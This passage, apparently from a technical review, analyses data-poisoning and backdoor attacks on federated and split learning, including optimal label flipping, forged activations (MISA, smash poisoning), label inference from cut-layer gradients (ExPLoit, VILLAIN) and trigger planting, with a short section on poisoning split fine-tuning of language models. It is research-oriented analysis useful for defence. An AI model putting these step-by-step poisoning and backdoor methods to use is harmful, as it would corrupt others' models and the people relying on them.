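2. Find the label with the highest score and subtract the score of the clean label. The difference is the gain from flipping that example.
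3. Flip the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker controls three examples and may flip one.

| Example | Score of clean label | Score of best label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

It flips A, which lowers the inner product by 0.7/3, or about 0.23, if these three examples make up the whole batch. With a budget of two, it would also flip B. It would not flip C even with a budget of three, because C's clean label is already the most harmful one available.

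In the availability attack, a class scores highly for an input if the model gives that class too much probability on similar inputs, because the honest gradient corrects the model's current errors. The attacker therefore chooses false labels that reinforce mistakes the model is already making.

### What the proof covers

This rule is optimal because each flip lowers the inner product by its own gain divided by N, regardless of the other examples, and every flip uses the same amount of budget. If an attacker flipped one example and left out another with a larger gain, swapping the two would lower the inner product further. The best choice is therefore to flip the examples with the largest positive gains, up to the budget. With 100 examples and ten classes, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the labels, but the attacker only has to compute 1,000 scores and run one sort.

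El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that the rule is exactly optimal for softmax regression in a single round, for a fixed reference direction, when the server takes the mean. "Optimal" refers to the inner product, not the model's final accuracy. The two are related because a small step with learning rate η changes the honest loss by about −η times the inner product of the honest gradient with g, so a negative inner product makes the model worse on honest data.

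The proof doesn't show that repeating the rule at every step does the most damage over a whole training run. Labels flipped at one step change the model the attacker faces at later steps, so a less harmful choice now might lead to a model that is easier to damage later. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for a globally optimal attack to future work.

The proof also doesn't cover deeper networks. An attacker can treat the activations entering the last layer as fixed inputs and apply the rule there, but the flips also change the gradients of earlier layers, and the scores don't include that effect. The argument also fails under the median or the trimmed mean, because the effects of separate flips are no longer additive.

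### Optimised flips against random flips

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with every image scaled to length 1 and data spread evenly across clients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained softmax regression and a two-layer neural network for 200 epochs and averaged the results of six runs. They compared the greedy rule with an attacker that flipped the same number of labels but chose the examples and the false labels at random.

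At equal budgets, optimised flips generally lowered test accuracy more than random flips, and the drop was measurable even when the attacker changed only a small fraction of the batch. Random flips add just as much noise to the labels, so the extra damage must come from the choice of flips. The rule also worked on the two-layer network. Scaling the images helped the attacker. Without scaling, the inputs with the largest values can dominate the ranking whatever their direction, which narrows the gap between optimised and random flips in some settings.

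El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the attacker's power with two numbers: the fraction k of the data whose labels it can access, and the fraction b of those labels it may flip. The product kb is the share of all labels it can change. On a simpler task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, they varied k and b separately. For the same kb, a larger k was often more damaging than a larger b.

This makes sense given the rule. An attacker with k = 10% and b = 100% can change a tenth of the labels, but it has to use the examples it was given, including those with tiny gains. With k = 100% and b = 10%, it can change just as many, and it picks the most harmful tenth of the whole batch. For a given batch, adding examples to choose from can never reduce the best total gain, since the attacker can ignore them.

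Access to many labels is a strange assumption for a single malicious client, which can change all the labels it holds but no others. The assumption fits a compromised annotation tool much better, if the tool supplies labels to many hospitals and the attacker changes a few at each. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention compromised annotation tools as a possible route, along with dishonest crowd workers and employees of a data provider.

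### Median, trimmed mean and gradient norms

The greedy rule assumes that the server takes a plain mean of the clients' updates. This is a reasonable starting point, since Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed 14 federated platforms and simulators and found that most rely on simple aggregation. The rule also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. On the two-layer network, it did nearly as much damage as Little is Enough, the forged-gradient attack that hides within the honest clients' normal variation.

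I would not conclude from this that flipping labels is generally almost as powerful as forging gradients. When El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the Little is Enough attack, they divided each batch among 100 clients and fixed the shift at three standard deviations. The trimmed mean dropped the top and bottom 10% of values, so when more than 10% of clients were malicious, some forged values survived the trimming. A larger shift would then have moved the average further.

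They also matched the two attacks by the share of corrupted contributions, which is not quite a fair comparison. A forger who corrupts 5% of contributions controls five clients in 100. An attacker who flips a tenth of the labels at 50 clients also corrupts 5% of the data but influences ten times as many updates. A robust aggregator that relies on an honest majority of clients may be much weaker against the second attacker.

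El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi divided the average length of the malicious clients' gradients by that of the honest clients' gradients, and found that flipping labels did not make the malicious gradients conspicuously large.

| Dataset | Softmax regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.028 | 1.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

All four ratios are within 3% of 1, so a server that clips or rejects unusually long gradients would hardly affect this attack. In softmax regression with inputs of length 1, and leaving aside the constant term, the gradient of one example also can't be longer than √2, whatever its label.

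The close match may partly depend on how uncertain the model is. If it gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, an example's gradient has length 0.95 with any label. But if it gives the correct class 0.99 and one other class 0.01, the correct label produces a gradient of length 0.014 and a false label produces one of length 1.4. With a very confident model, flips could therefore stand out far more than they do in these averages. Length also doesn't measure direction, and the attack chooses its flips to oppose the honest direction.

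### What the attacker has to know

The main weakness of the evidence is how much the tested attacker could see. Although its write access was tightly limited, at every step it read the current parameters and all the gradients before choosing which labels to flip.

An ordinary federated client cannot see the other clients' current gradients. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who could see them would still have to wait for the slowest honest client before preparing its own update, and might then miss the server's deadline. They also consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients, whereas El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's tests with robust aggregators used budgets from 5% to 45%.

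If the client estimates the honest gradient instead, the rule chooses the best flips for the estimated direction, which may not be the best for the true one. Small errors may not change the choice. In the three-example case, the gains of A and B differ by 0.6, so the attacker still picks A if each estimated gain is off by less than 0.3. When many examples have similar gains, the ranking is less reliable, but choosing the wrong example also weakens the attack less. The version that steers towards chosen weights needs only the current model and a target, not the honest gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derived that version, but their experiments focused on availability attacks.

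El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also discuss an attacker that knows only the architecture and chooses its flips on a surrogate model. They expect this version to be weaker but did not test it. The assumption of full access therefore matters a lot when judging the threat from an ordinary participant.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a simpler attack of this kind. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the compromised clients' honest data, then changes each label to the one with the lowest probability under the surrogate. This beat a fixed flipping rule on some datasets but not others, and it worked less well when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. With 0.1% of clients compromised and plain averaging, the better of the two rules lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. To cause even these small losses, each malicious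 client had to train on at least 20,000 examples, while honest clients had a few dozen on average. The attackers produced the extra examples by adding noise to existing ones, so the attack changed inputs as well as labels.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also doubt that an attacker who can read the model's weights would poison data instead of forging its update. On a phone, the model being trained is separate from the one that makes predictions, so reading its weights already requires breaking into the device. This objection is weaker in collaborations where participants receive the global model in return for contributing data, another setting that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention.

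*Label Poisoning Is All You Need* introduced FLIP, an attack on centralised training that plants a backdoor by corrupting carefully chosen labels and leaves every training image clean. With 2% of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%. Planting a backdoor is a narrower goal than that of an availability attack, because the model only has to learn one extra association and the attacker doesn't have to overcome what the model learns from honest data about every class.

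## Poisoning split learning when clients hold their own labels

Clients can also flip labels in horizontal split learning. They never see the top model, but in the plain version and in SplitFed they supply the labels used to train it.

### One poisoned example in SplitFed

A minimal example is a network with one parameter on each side of the cut. The bottom model multiplies the input by a = 1, the top model multiplies the activation by b = 3, and the loss is the squared error. An input of 2 with the label 10 gives an activation of 2 and a prediction of 6. The gradient for b is 2·(6 − 10)·2 = −16. The cut-layer gradient is 2·(6 − 10)·3 = −24, and the client multiplies it by the input to get −48 for a.

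If the client sends the label 0 instead, these three numbers become 24, 36 and 72. The false label alone reverses the direction of training on both sides of the cut.

Suppose five clients hold this example and one of them flips the label. In V1, the main server averages the gradients for b and gets −8 instead of −16. The fed server's average of the bottom models corresponds to a gradient of −24 instead of −48. Federated learning would produce the same two averages, because moving the cut changes which machine computes each part of the gradient but not the gradient itself. With plain averaging and one step per round, a data poisoner therefore has the same influence in V1 as in federated learning, wherever the cut is.

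In V2, the main server updates the top model after each client, so the effect of a poisoner depends on when it takes its turn. At a learning rate of 0.01, five honest clients would raise b from 3 to 3.68. With one poisoner among the five, b ends at 3.40 if the poisoner goes first and 3.28 if it goes last, when no honest client follows to offset its update. Honest clients that train after the poisoner also receive cut-layer gradients from a top model the poison has already changed. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Gajbhiye and colleagues found V2 considerably less robust to label flipping than V1.

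### Three ways to relabel

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, tested three label attacks on SplitFed:

- **Targeted:** malicious clients relabel the class that the model recognises best as the class it recognises second best.
- **Distance-based:** they choose the source class in a similar way, then find the input from another class that lies furthest from it in Euclidean distance and use that input's label. An image of a 1 might become a 5.
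- **Untargeted:** they give every example they hold the same label. The paper describes this attack as random flipping, but the experiments used a single class.

One task was to classify MNIST digits, with ten clients and a network of ten dense layers. The other was to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five types, with 26,490 samples, five clients and a six-layer convolutional network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

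| Data | Layers on the client | No attack | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 96.46 | 20% | 95.92 | 96.13 | 96.09 |
| MNIST | 2 | 96.46 | 40% | 89.86 | 91.35 | 90.77 |
| MNIST | 4 | 96.54 | 20% | 95.54 | 94.89 | 95.37 |
| MNIST | 4 | 96.54 | 40% | 86.06 | 90.58 | 88.56 |
| ECG | 2 | 88.87 | 20% | 86.99 | 88.23 | 87.99 |
| ECG | 2 | 88.87 | 40% | 33.87 | 83.19 | 76.67 |
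| ECG | 3 | 88.89 | 20% | 75.00 | 87.42 | 79.77 |
| ECG | 3 | 88.89 | 40% | 26.50 | 82.62 | 75.46 |

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla report each drop in accuracy as a percentage of the clean accuracy, so they give the largest drop, about 62 percentage points, as 71.31%. They attribute the 86.06% on MNIST to 20% malicious clients in the text but list it under 40% in the table.

With 20% of clients malicious, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than two points. The exceptions were the untargeted and distance-based attacks on the ECG network with three client layers. The untargeted attack usually did the most damage, but it corrupts every label a malicious client holds, whereas the targeted and distance-based attacks corrupt one class. Those two change roughly the same number of labels, so comparing them is fairer. On the ECG data with 40% of clients malicious, the distance-based attack lowered accuracy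 by about seven points more than the targeted one.

The collapse on the ECG data should be interpreted with caution. Two of the five clients were malicious and put the same label on 40% of the training examples. By the majority arithmetic for label flipping, the model should still have classified most heartbeats correctly. Zahir Ismail and Shukla's preprint gives per-class results for the model with two client layers. It found 97% of the cases of one heartbeat type, but only 10% of the heartbeats it assigned to that type belonged there, because it was putting nearly everything into that class. The clean model had recognised only half the cases of this type, its worst result for any class. If the attackers chose this label, they did not follow the paper's rule of picking the class with the highest accuracy.

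The rules for choosing classes also assume more read access than a SplitFed client has. All three attacks depend on how well the model recognises each class, but the client is supposed to know nothing about the model and to change only labels. Predictions stay on the main server during training. A client could perhaps guess which classes the model recognises well from the cut-layer gradients it receives, which tend to be small for examples the model already gets right.

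In all twelve comparisons in the table, the damage is greater when the client holds more layers. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's explanation is that a larger client segment gives the attacker more room. That is doubtful for an attacker who only flips labels, because such a client does not manipulate its layers, and in the simplest form of V1 the position of the cut does not affect the attacker's influence. The pattern may come from an implementation detail, such as the two servers updating their halves on different schedules.

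### The attack-surface argument

The idea that a smaller client segment leaves less room for attack comes from work on forged updates. In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker with more parameters can hide a larger change. If every parameter has the same standard deviation σ, shifting each of a million parameters by σ moves the model 1,000σ, while the same inconspicuous shift to 10,000 parameters moves it only 100σ. A SplitFed client submits only the bottom model to the fed server, so it should be able to do less harm.

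In a test of this, 20 of 100 clients forged their bottom-model updates. The attackers knew the honest clients' gradients and tailored the attack to the aggregation rule. As in Little is Enough, they shifted the average honest update by a multiple of the standard deviation. Here they chose the multiple that moved the aggregate furthest. The main server processed clients in sequence, as in V2. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for three cuts and for ordinary federated learning.

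| Network and rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 | 29.19 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| VGG11, median | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Small network, trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |
| Small network, median | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8 |

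AlexNet and VGG11 are image classifiers, here trained on CIFAR-10. The small network learned handwritten characters from FEMNIST.

Khan and colleagues summarise the results as a fivefold reduction in damage. That figure fits AlexNet with the shallowest cut and the trimmed mean, where the damage falls from 49.3 to 9.05 points. With the deepest cut, the same attack still does 41.42 points of damage, and with the median the benefit disappears for both CIFAR-10 networks. The protection comes from giving the client very few layers, so a SplitFed system that gives the client most of the network has hardly any protection.

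The FEMNIST results are less comparable because the first attempts left accuracy below 10%, so the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth and started poisoning only after several clean rounds. They also varied the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Accuracy began to fall at 2% and dropped sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut was no more accurate than random guessing.

The argument is sound for a client that forges its bottom model, but it gives little reason to expect less harm from poisoned data. A data poisoner cannot set parameters one by one in any case, and its examples train both the top and bottom models. Khan and colleagues did not test attacks through the activations but suggested them as future work.

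### MISA and the misfit between the two halves

Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023) took up that suggestion in *MISA*. Their malicious clients send forged activations to attack the top model and forged updates to attack the bottom model, so that the two models no longer work together.

For the top model, a malicious client replaces each activation x with

0.05·x + 0.95·x̄ − 1.5·δ,

where x̄ and δ are the mean and standard deviation of the attackers' activations for the same label. If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.4, an activation of 3.0 becomes 1.45 and one of 1.0 becomes 1.35. The top model then learns to associate the label with a narrow range of shifted values. The small contribution from x keeps the forged activations from being identical, which would make them easy to spot.

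The client submits a bottom model whose total squared distance from the honest models is no greater than that of the most remote honest model. It chooses among three directions for altering the model, learning over the rounds which one deflects the global model most, and searches for the largest change the distance limit allows.

Wan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and a cut after the third of five convolutional layers. The table gives losses in percentage points.

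| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 52.13% | 73.78% | 72.79% |
| Label flipping | 6.87 | 7.06 | 7.03 |
| Attack by Khan and colleagues | 42.13 | 27.77 | 30.78 |
| MISA | 15.19 | 32.97 | 37.86 |
| MISA, activations only | 5.90 | 4.57 | 5.56 |
| MISA, bottom model only | 4.82 | 29.96 | 22.66 |

Under the median, the two halves of the attack together caused a loss of 37.86 points, compared with 28.22 for the sum of their separate effects. The excess was similar under Krum. This supports the idea that the misfit itself does damage, though under the trimmed mean the combined loss was slightly smaller than the sum.

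The forged activations were weak on their own, doing less harm than label flipping under all three rules. Label flipping is the only attack in the table that requires changing only the data. Its effect stayed fairly stable as the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 25%, whereas MISA became much more damaging.

Wan and colleagues present MISA as refuting Khan and colleagues' claim that SplitFed is robust, but the two papers tested different attackers. Khan and colleagues' attacker knew the aggregation rule but could forge only the bottom model, whereas MISA's attacker doesn't know the rule but can also forge activations. MISA's attacker does need more knowledge than Wan and colleagues suggest, because the formula for its bottom model uses the honest clients' current bottom models, which an ordinary client never sees. It could substitute clean models trained by the clients it controls,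 with some loss of accuracy.

Wan and colleagues also found that every attack did more damage when the client held more layers. At their cut, the 2022 attack did about as much damage as it had at the middle cut of AlexNet. MISA is therefore consistent with the narrower claim that a client with a small bottom model has less room to forge it, but it shows that a server cannot judge the security of SplitFed from the bottom model alone.

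### Activations and gradients from earlier rounds

MISA shifts activations by a fixed statistical formula. *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced smash poisoning. According to the survey of split fine-tuning, this attack uses past gradients to choose the direction of the shift.

The client has to send its activations before the server returns their gradient, so it uses a gradient it already has. In its simplest form, the client sends

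z′ = z + ε·g_old,

where z is the honest activation, g_old a cut-layer gradient from an earlier round and ε the size of the change. With z = (1.0, 2.0), g_old = (0.5, −1) and ε = 0.1, it sends (1.05, 1.9). If the old gradient still holds, the loss on this example rises by about 0.1·(0.5² + 1²) = 0.125. The attack needs neither the top model nor any information about other clients. The old gradient is a poor guide, though, if the top model has changed a lot since then or if the gradient belonged to an example with a different label.

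Raising the loss on the poisoned batch does not always make the model worse. If the label stays correct, the top model learns to give the right answer for shifted activations, which resembles adversarial training, a standard method for making models robust. False labels remove this benefit, and the survey reports that combining smash poisoning with label poisoning made the attack much stronger. Wu and colleagues also combined smash poisoning with poisoned datasets and forged weights. In simulations on four datasets, they found that most of the attacks, including those that combined activations with labels or weights, either could disrupt a converged model or left damage that lasted after the attack stopped. The number of clients, the size of the bottleneck and the type of split all affected robustness.

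### Changed data or a broken protocol

A client that flips labels follows the SplitFed protocol exactly. The attack by Khan and colleagues breaks the protocol in what the client sends to the fed server, smash poisoning in what it sends to the main server, and MISA in both. Two papers on defences, *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), each compare these kinds of attack in the same system. *HealSplit* used ten clients and *TOFD* used 100. Both made 20% of clients malicious and trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging, in percent.

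| What malicious clients change | Changed data is enough | HealSplit | TOFD, even data | TOFD, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.90 | 95.58 | 93.63 |
| Inputs | Yes | 10.12 | 10.73 | 10.29 |
| Labels | Yes | 79.23 | 60.02 | 48.53 |
| Activations | No | 96.90 | 91.87 | 74.95 |
| Bottom-model weights | No | 44.74 | 18.56 | 16.21 |
| Labels and activations | No | 64.82 | 43.01 | 29.34 |
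| Weights and activations | No | 68.22 | 65.72 | 56.27 |

Changed inputs reduced the model's accuracy to chance in every setting and did more damage than forged weights. This is the strongest reported result for data poisoning in SplitFed, but the poisoned inputs may lie far outside the range of valid pixels. The definition of the attack in both papers sets no bound on the perturbation added to the input, and Xie and colleagues list an "image update rate" of 10,000 among their settings. Inputs that far out of range can produce enormous activations and gradients, which a plain mean does not limit, and any server or client software that checks pixel values would stop them. The label results do not have this problem, since a false label is still a valid label.

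Poisoning activations alone did little when clients had similar data, as in Wan and colleagues' test. Adding poisoned activations to false labels made the attack stronger, but adding them to forged weights made it weaker, the opposite of the misfit effect in MISA. Attacking both halves at once therefore does not necessarily do more harm, although the attacks differ in their details and Xie and Lyu's result for forged weights alone had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points across runs.

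A client might also try to produce harmful activations with data alone. It knows the bottom model, so it can search for an input whose activations come close to the forged ones, much as Bouaziz and colleagues searched for images that produce a chosen gradient. But some forged activations are impossible to produce from any input. If the cut follows a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, the bottom model's activations are never negative. MISA would turn an average activation of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, into −0.3.

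Backdoor attacks can also go beyond data poisoning. In the basic version, a client changes only its inputs and labels, which is pure data poisoning. Shabbir and colleagues describe a stronger version by Yu and colleagues, in which the client also trains an auxiliary model to separate triggered examples from clean ones at the cut layer. This makes the backdoor more persistent but requires changing how the bottom model trains. In U-shaped split learning, *ZORRO* assumes that the server can exclude a client once it traces a protocol deviation to that client, for instance when the client fails a cryptographic proof that it computed its part correctly. A client that poisons only its data would still follow the protocol, so the server would find no such deviation.

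### Split fine-tuning of language models

Companies can use split learning, plain or U-shaped, to adapt a large language model to private text without holding the whole model.

The usual distinction between poisoning inputs and poisoning labels mostly doesn't apply to language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so its labels are the input text shifted by one place. For the sentence "the valve is safe to open", the model should predict "safe" after "the valve is". A client that replaces "safe" with "unsafe" changes the label at that point and the input for every later prediction. A client that controls the text therefore controls both, without having to forge anything.

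There is little direct evidence of how much damage this can do. The 2026 survey lists label flipping, smash poisoning, MISA and client-side backdoors as threats to split fine-tuning, but none of them is among the methods it marks as designed for language models or tested on them. Although the survey treats their core ideas as transferable in theory, the losses reported above come from experiments on digits, small photographs and heartbeats, mostly with networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and often updates only a small share of its parameters, so the percentages should not carry over directly.

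Fine-tuning may also let the attacker infer more about the server's layers. The survey describes privacy attacks that exploit the fact that a fine-tuned model usually stays close to the public model it started from. A poisoning client could plausibly exploit this too, by using the public weights as a surrogate for the server's layers and testing poisoned text on them privately. This would not work if the server kept the original model secret. The survey also notes that when clients take turns, training can overwrite what the model learned from earlier clients. Poison from an early client might fade in the same way, while the last client's poison would remain in the finished model because no later client would overwrite it.

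## Poisoning split learning without access to the labels

Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will repay a loan. It knows who repaid in the past, and a retailer knows what the same customers buy. In vertical split learning, the retailer is a client without labels, and the bank is the server, which combines the retailer's activations with those from its own data.

A dishonest retailer might want the bank to approve certain applicants regardless of what the bank's own records show. The retailer could plant a backdoor, so that a trigger in its share of an applicant's data makes the model predict "will repay".

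### Why the attack has to be clean-label

A SplitFed client can put a trigger on any example and change its label to the target label, but the retailer can't change labels because the bank attaches the true label to every customer. If 95% of all customers repay and the retailer adds the trigger to customers at random, about 95% of the triggered customers will repay too, so the trigger carries no information about the label. The model learns to associate the trigger with the target label only if the two appear together much more often than they would by chance.

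The retailer therefore has to find customers who repaid and add the trigger to their data, which is a clean-label attack. Khan and Michalas likewise note that a client without labels has to infer them before it can plant a backdoor. Even if the client infers every label correctly, this attack is harder than a dirty-label one. Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, point out that the triggered examples still contain the ordinary features of the target class, so the model can learn from those instead of the trigger.

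### How the cut-layer gradient leaks the label

A classifier's last layer produces a score s_j for each class j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the correct class y:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

L = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ exp(s_k)

The derivative of the second term of L with respect to s_j is p_j. The derivative of the first term is −1 if j is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient of L with respect to the scores is therefore p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Its entries are the same prediction errors as in the label-flipping rule.

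With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.67, −0.76, 0.09). Only the correct class has a negative entry, so a client that received this gradient could identify the label. This can happen in systems where the clients compute the scores and the server only adds them and applies the softmax.

Now put one linear layer between the cut and the scores. If W_j lists the weights that connect the client's activations to the score of class j, the cut-layer gradient is

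Σ p_j·W_j − W_y.

The table shows the result for two activations and the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with the same probabilities as before.

| Correct class | Gradient at the scores | Cut-layer gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | (−0.42, 0.15) |
| 2 | (0.67, −0.76, 0.09) | (0.58, −0.85) |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) | (1.58, 1.15) |

The client doesn't know the weights, so it can no longer tell the label from the signs. But the three labels still produce gradients in quite different directions. Another example of class 2, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, has the cut-layer gradient (0.2, −0.8). Its cosine with the class 2 gradient in the table is 0.94, and its cosines with the other two are negative. (The derivation that Xuan and colleagues published leaves out the probabilities and gives the gradient as W_y alone, but their conclusion that examples of one class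 have similar gradients still holds here.)

With two classes, the formula simplifies to (1 − p_y)·(W_other − W_y). The two labels produce gradients in exactly opposite directions, so the retailer could sort the customers in a batch into two groups without error. It would then need to know only one customer's label to work out which label each group has.

The attacker might be able to infer the labels from the length of the gradients alone. A gradient's length is proportional to 1 − p_y, the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. If 5% of customers default and the model so far predicts a 5% risk for everyone, a defaulter's gradient is 19 times as long as anyone else's. Li and colleagues used this difference to build a label inference attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi note in *ExPLoit* that the attack works only for two classes of very unequal size.

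With several layers above the cut, the gradient becomes Jᵀ(p − e_y), where J contains the rates at which the scores change with the client's activations. J differs between examples, depends on the other clients' activations and changes as the top model trains, so two examples of the same class may have gradients pointing in different directions. The gradient still shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the correct answer. The gradients therefore still follow a statistical pattern, which an attacker can exploit with more work.

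A client can sometimes infer labels from gradients averaged over a batch. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) reports recovering over 90% of labels for large batches when the client sees only these averages.

### ExPLoit: replaying the training

Kariyappa and Qureshi recover labels through several layers. Their client trains honestly and records the activations it sends and the gradients it gets back. It then replays the training in private, with a surrogate for the top model and a guessed label for each example. Both start out random, and the client adjusts them to minimise

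E‖∇L − ∇L′‖ + λ₁·E[H(y′, p′)]/H(P) + λ₂·KL(P‖P′).

The first term measures how far the surrogate's cut-layer gradients ∇L′ are from the real ones. The second is the cross-entropy between the guessed labels y′ and the surrogate's predictions p′, scaled by the entropy of the class proportions P. It favours definite guesses that match the surrogate's predictions. The third keeps the proportions of the guessed labels, P′, close to the true ones.

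The attack needs no labelled examples, but the client has to know the number of classes and roughly how common each one is. The attack groups the examples by class without identifying which class each group represents. To identify the classes, the client needs one known example of each, or it can match the groups to the classes by size if the classes differ in size.

After ten epochs, ExPLoit correctly labeled more than 99% of the examples in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 94.4% in CIFAR-100, and 80.6% in Tiny-ImageNet. When the server held more of the network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 65.7%. Matching gradients alone was not enough on the harder datasets, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 20.4% without the second and third terms.

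ExPLoit is purely an inference attack, and a poisoner would have two problems with it. First, its labels become reliable later in training, when there is less of the training left to poison. After the first epoch it labelled only 30.7% of CIFAR-100 correctly, because the top model was still changing quickly. Second, Kariyappa and Qureshi's client holds all the features, whereas a retailer holds only some, which makes the top model harder to imitate. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested ExPLoit with only half of each CIFAR-10 image, and just 19% of the examples it assigned to the target class belonged there, compared with 10% by chance.

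### VILLAIN

In Bai and colleagues' own attack, the attacker looks only for examples of the target class instead of trying to label everything. The search starts from one example that the attacker knows belongs to that class. A retailer could easily get one, for instance by having an employee take out a loan and repay it.

**Inferring the labels.** The attacker first sends a customer's honest activations and records the length of the returned gradient. The next time that customer comes up, it sends the activations of another customer it knows to be in the target class. If the first customer is also in that class, the replacement fits the label and the gradient stays short. Otherwise, the mismatch makes the gradient longer. The attacker concludes that the customer is in the target class if the first gradient was short and the ratio of the second gradient's length to the first's is below a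 threshold.

Swapping activations for every sample would disturb training, so the attacker uses a small classifier to pick the most promising candidates, 14 in each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. The attacker also varies which target-class activations it sends, because the server might notice repeats.

**Designing the trigger.** The attacker picks the activations that vary most across examples and adds a repeating pattern of two increases followed by two decreases, all of the same size. The default size is 0.4 times the average standard deviation of those activations. If that deviation is 0.5, the pattern is +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and so on. Changes of this size are hard to spot because the activations already vary a lot.

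The attacker plants the pattern in examples it believes are in the target class, up to 1% of the training data. It randomly leaves out parts of the pattern and varies its strength so that the top model does not depend on one exact version. Before planting the pattern, the attacker trains its bottom model with a higher learning rate, which makes the top model rely more on the bottom model's activations.

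The table shows results for two clients, each holding half the features. Bank Marketing and Give-Me-Some-Credit are financial datasets, and the rest are image datasets. Inference precision is the share of examples assigned to the target class that actually belonged to it. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Inference precision | Attack success | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
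|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 78.3 | 76.9 |
| ImageNette | 90.4 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 94.1 | 97.8 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.2 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 78.4 |

Bai and colleagues write that accuracy on clean data falls by less than 1%, which is true of every dataset here except CIFAR-10, where it falls by 1.4 points.

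They also combined the same trigger with other ways of inferring labels, and the backdoor succeeded more often when the inferred labels were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, ExPLoit's inference had 19% precision, and the backdoor worked 17% of the time. A surrogate top model trained on a set of labelled examples reached 68% precision and 79% success, and an active version of that method reached 76% and 85%. Accurate labels were not sufficient, though, since VILLAIN's own inference gave only 24% success when the trigger was a fixed pattern that overwrote the activations, with no random variation.

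Adding clients weakens the attack by shrinking the attacker's share of the top model's input. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with four clients, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen, where the attacker supplied only a sixteenth of the input.

VILLAIN forges activations, but an attacker could do much of the same by changing the data. To send a known customer's activations under another customer's number, the retailer only has to copy the known customer's purchases into the other customer's record. Bai and colleagues also tried putting the trigger in the inputs. A trigger of size 3 worked more than 98% of the time on five of the six datasets, while ImageNette needed one of size 42. Changing the data can't reproduce the effect of VILLAIN's raised learning rate, and raising the rate breaks the protocol if the server sets it.

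### Poisoning only the inputs

Two attacks from 2023 are named BadVFL, and both put their triggers in the raw inputs. The one by Xuan and colleagues also needs only one known example of the target class, but it compares the directions of gradients instead of their lengths. In each batch, the attacker replaces its features for five examples with those of the known example. The gradients of these examples then differ only because of the other clients' features and the labels. The attacker assigns an example to the target class if its gradient has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the known example's gradient.

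Xuan and colleagues also address the weakness of clean-label poisoning by replacing the attacker's half of each chosen example with the same half of a random other example before adding the trigger. The trigger is then the only thing the poisoned examples consistently share on the attacker's side. With 1% of the data poisoned and a 4 × 4 pixel white square as the trigger, the backdoor worked 95.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.7%. On a set of film reviews, with the word "[START]" as the trigger, it worked 99.0% of the time. The client changes only its inputs and otherwise follows the protocol, so this is data poisoning in the strict sense.

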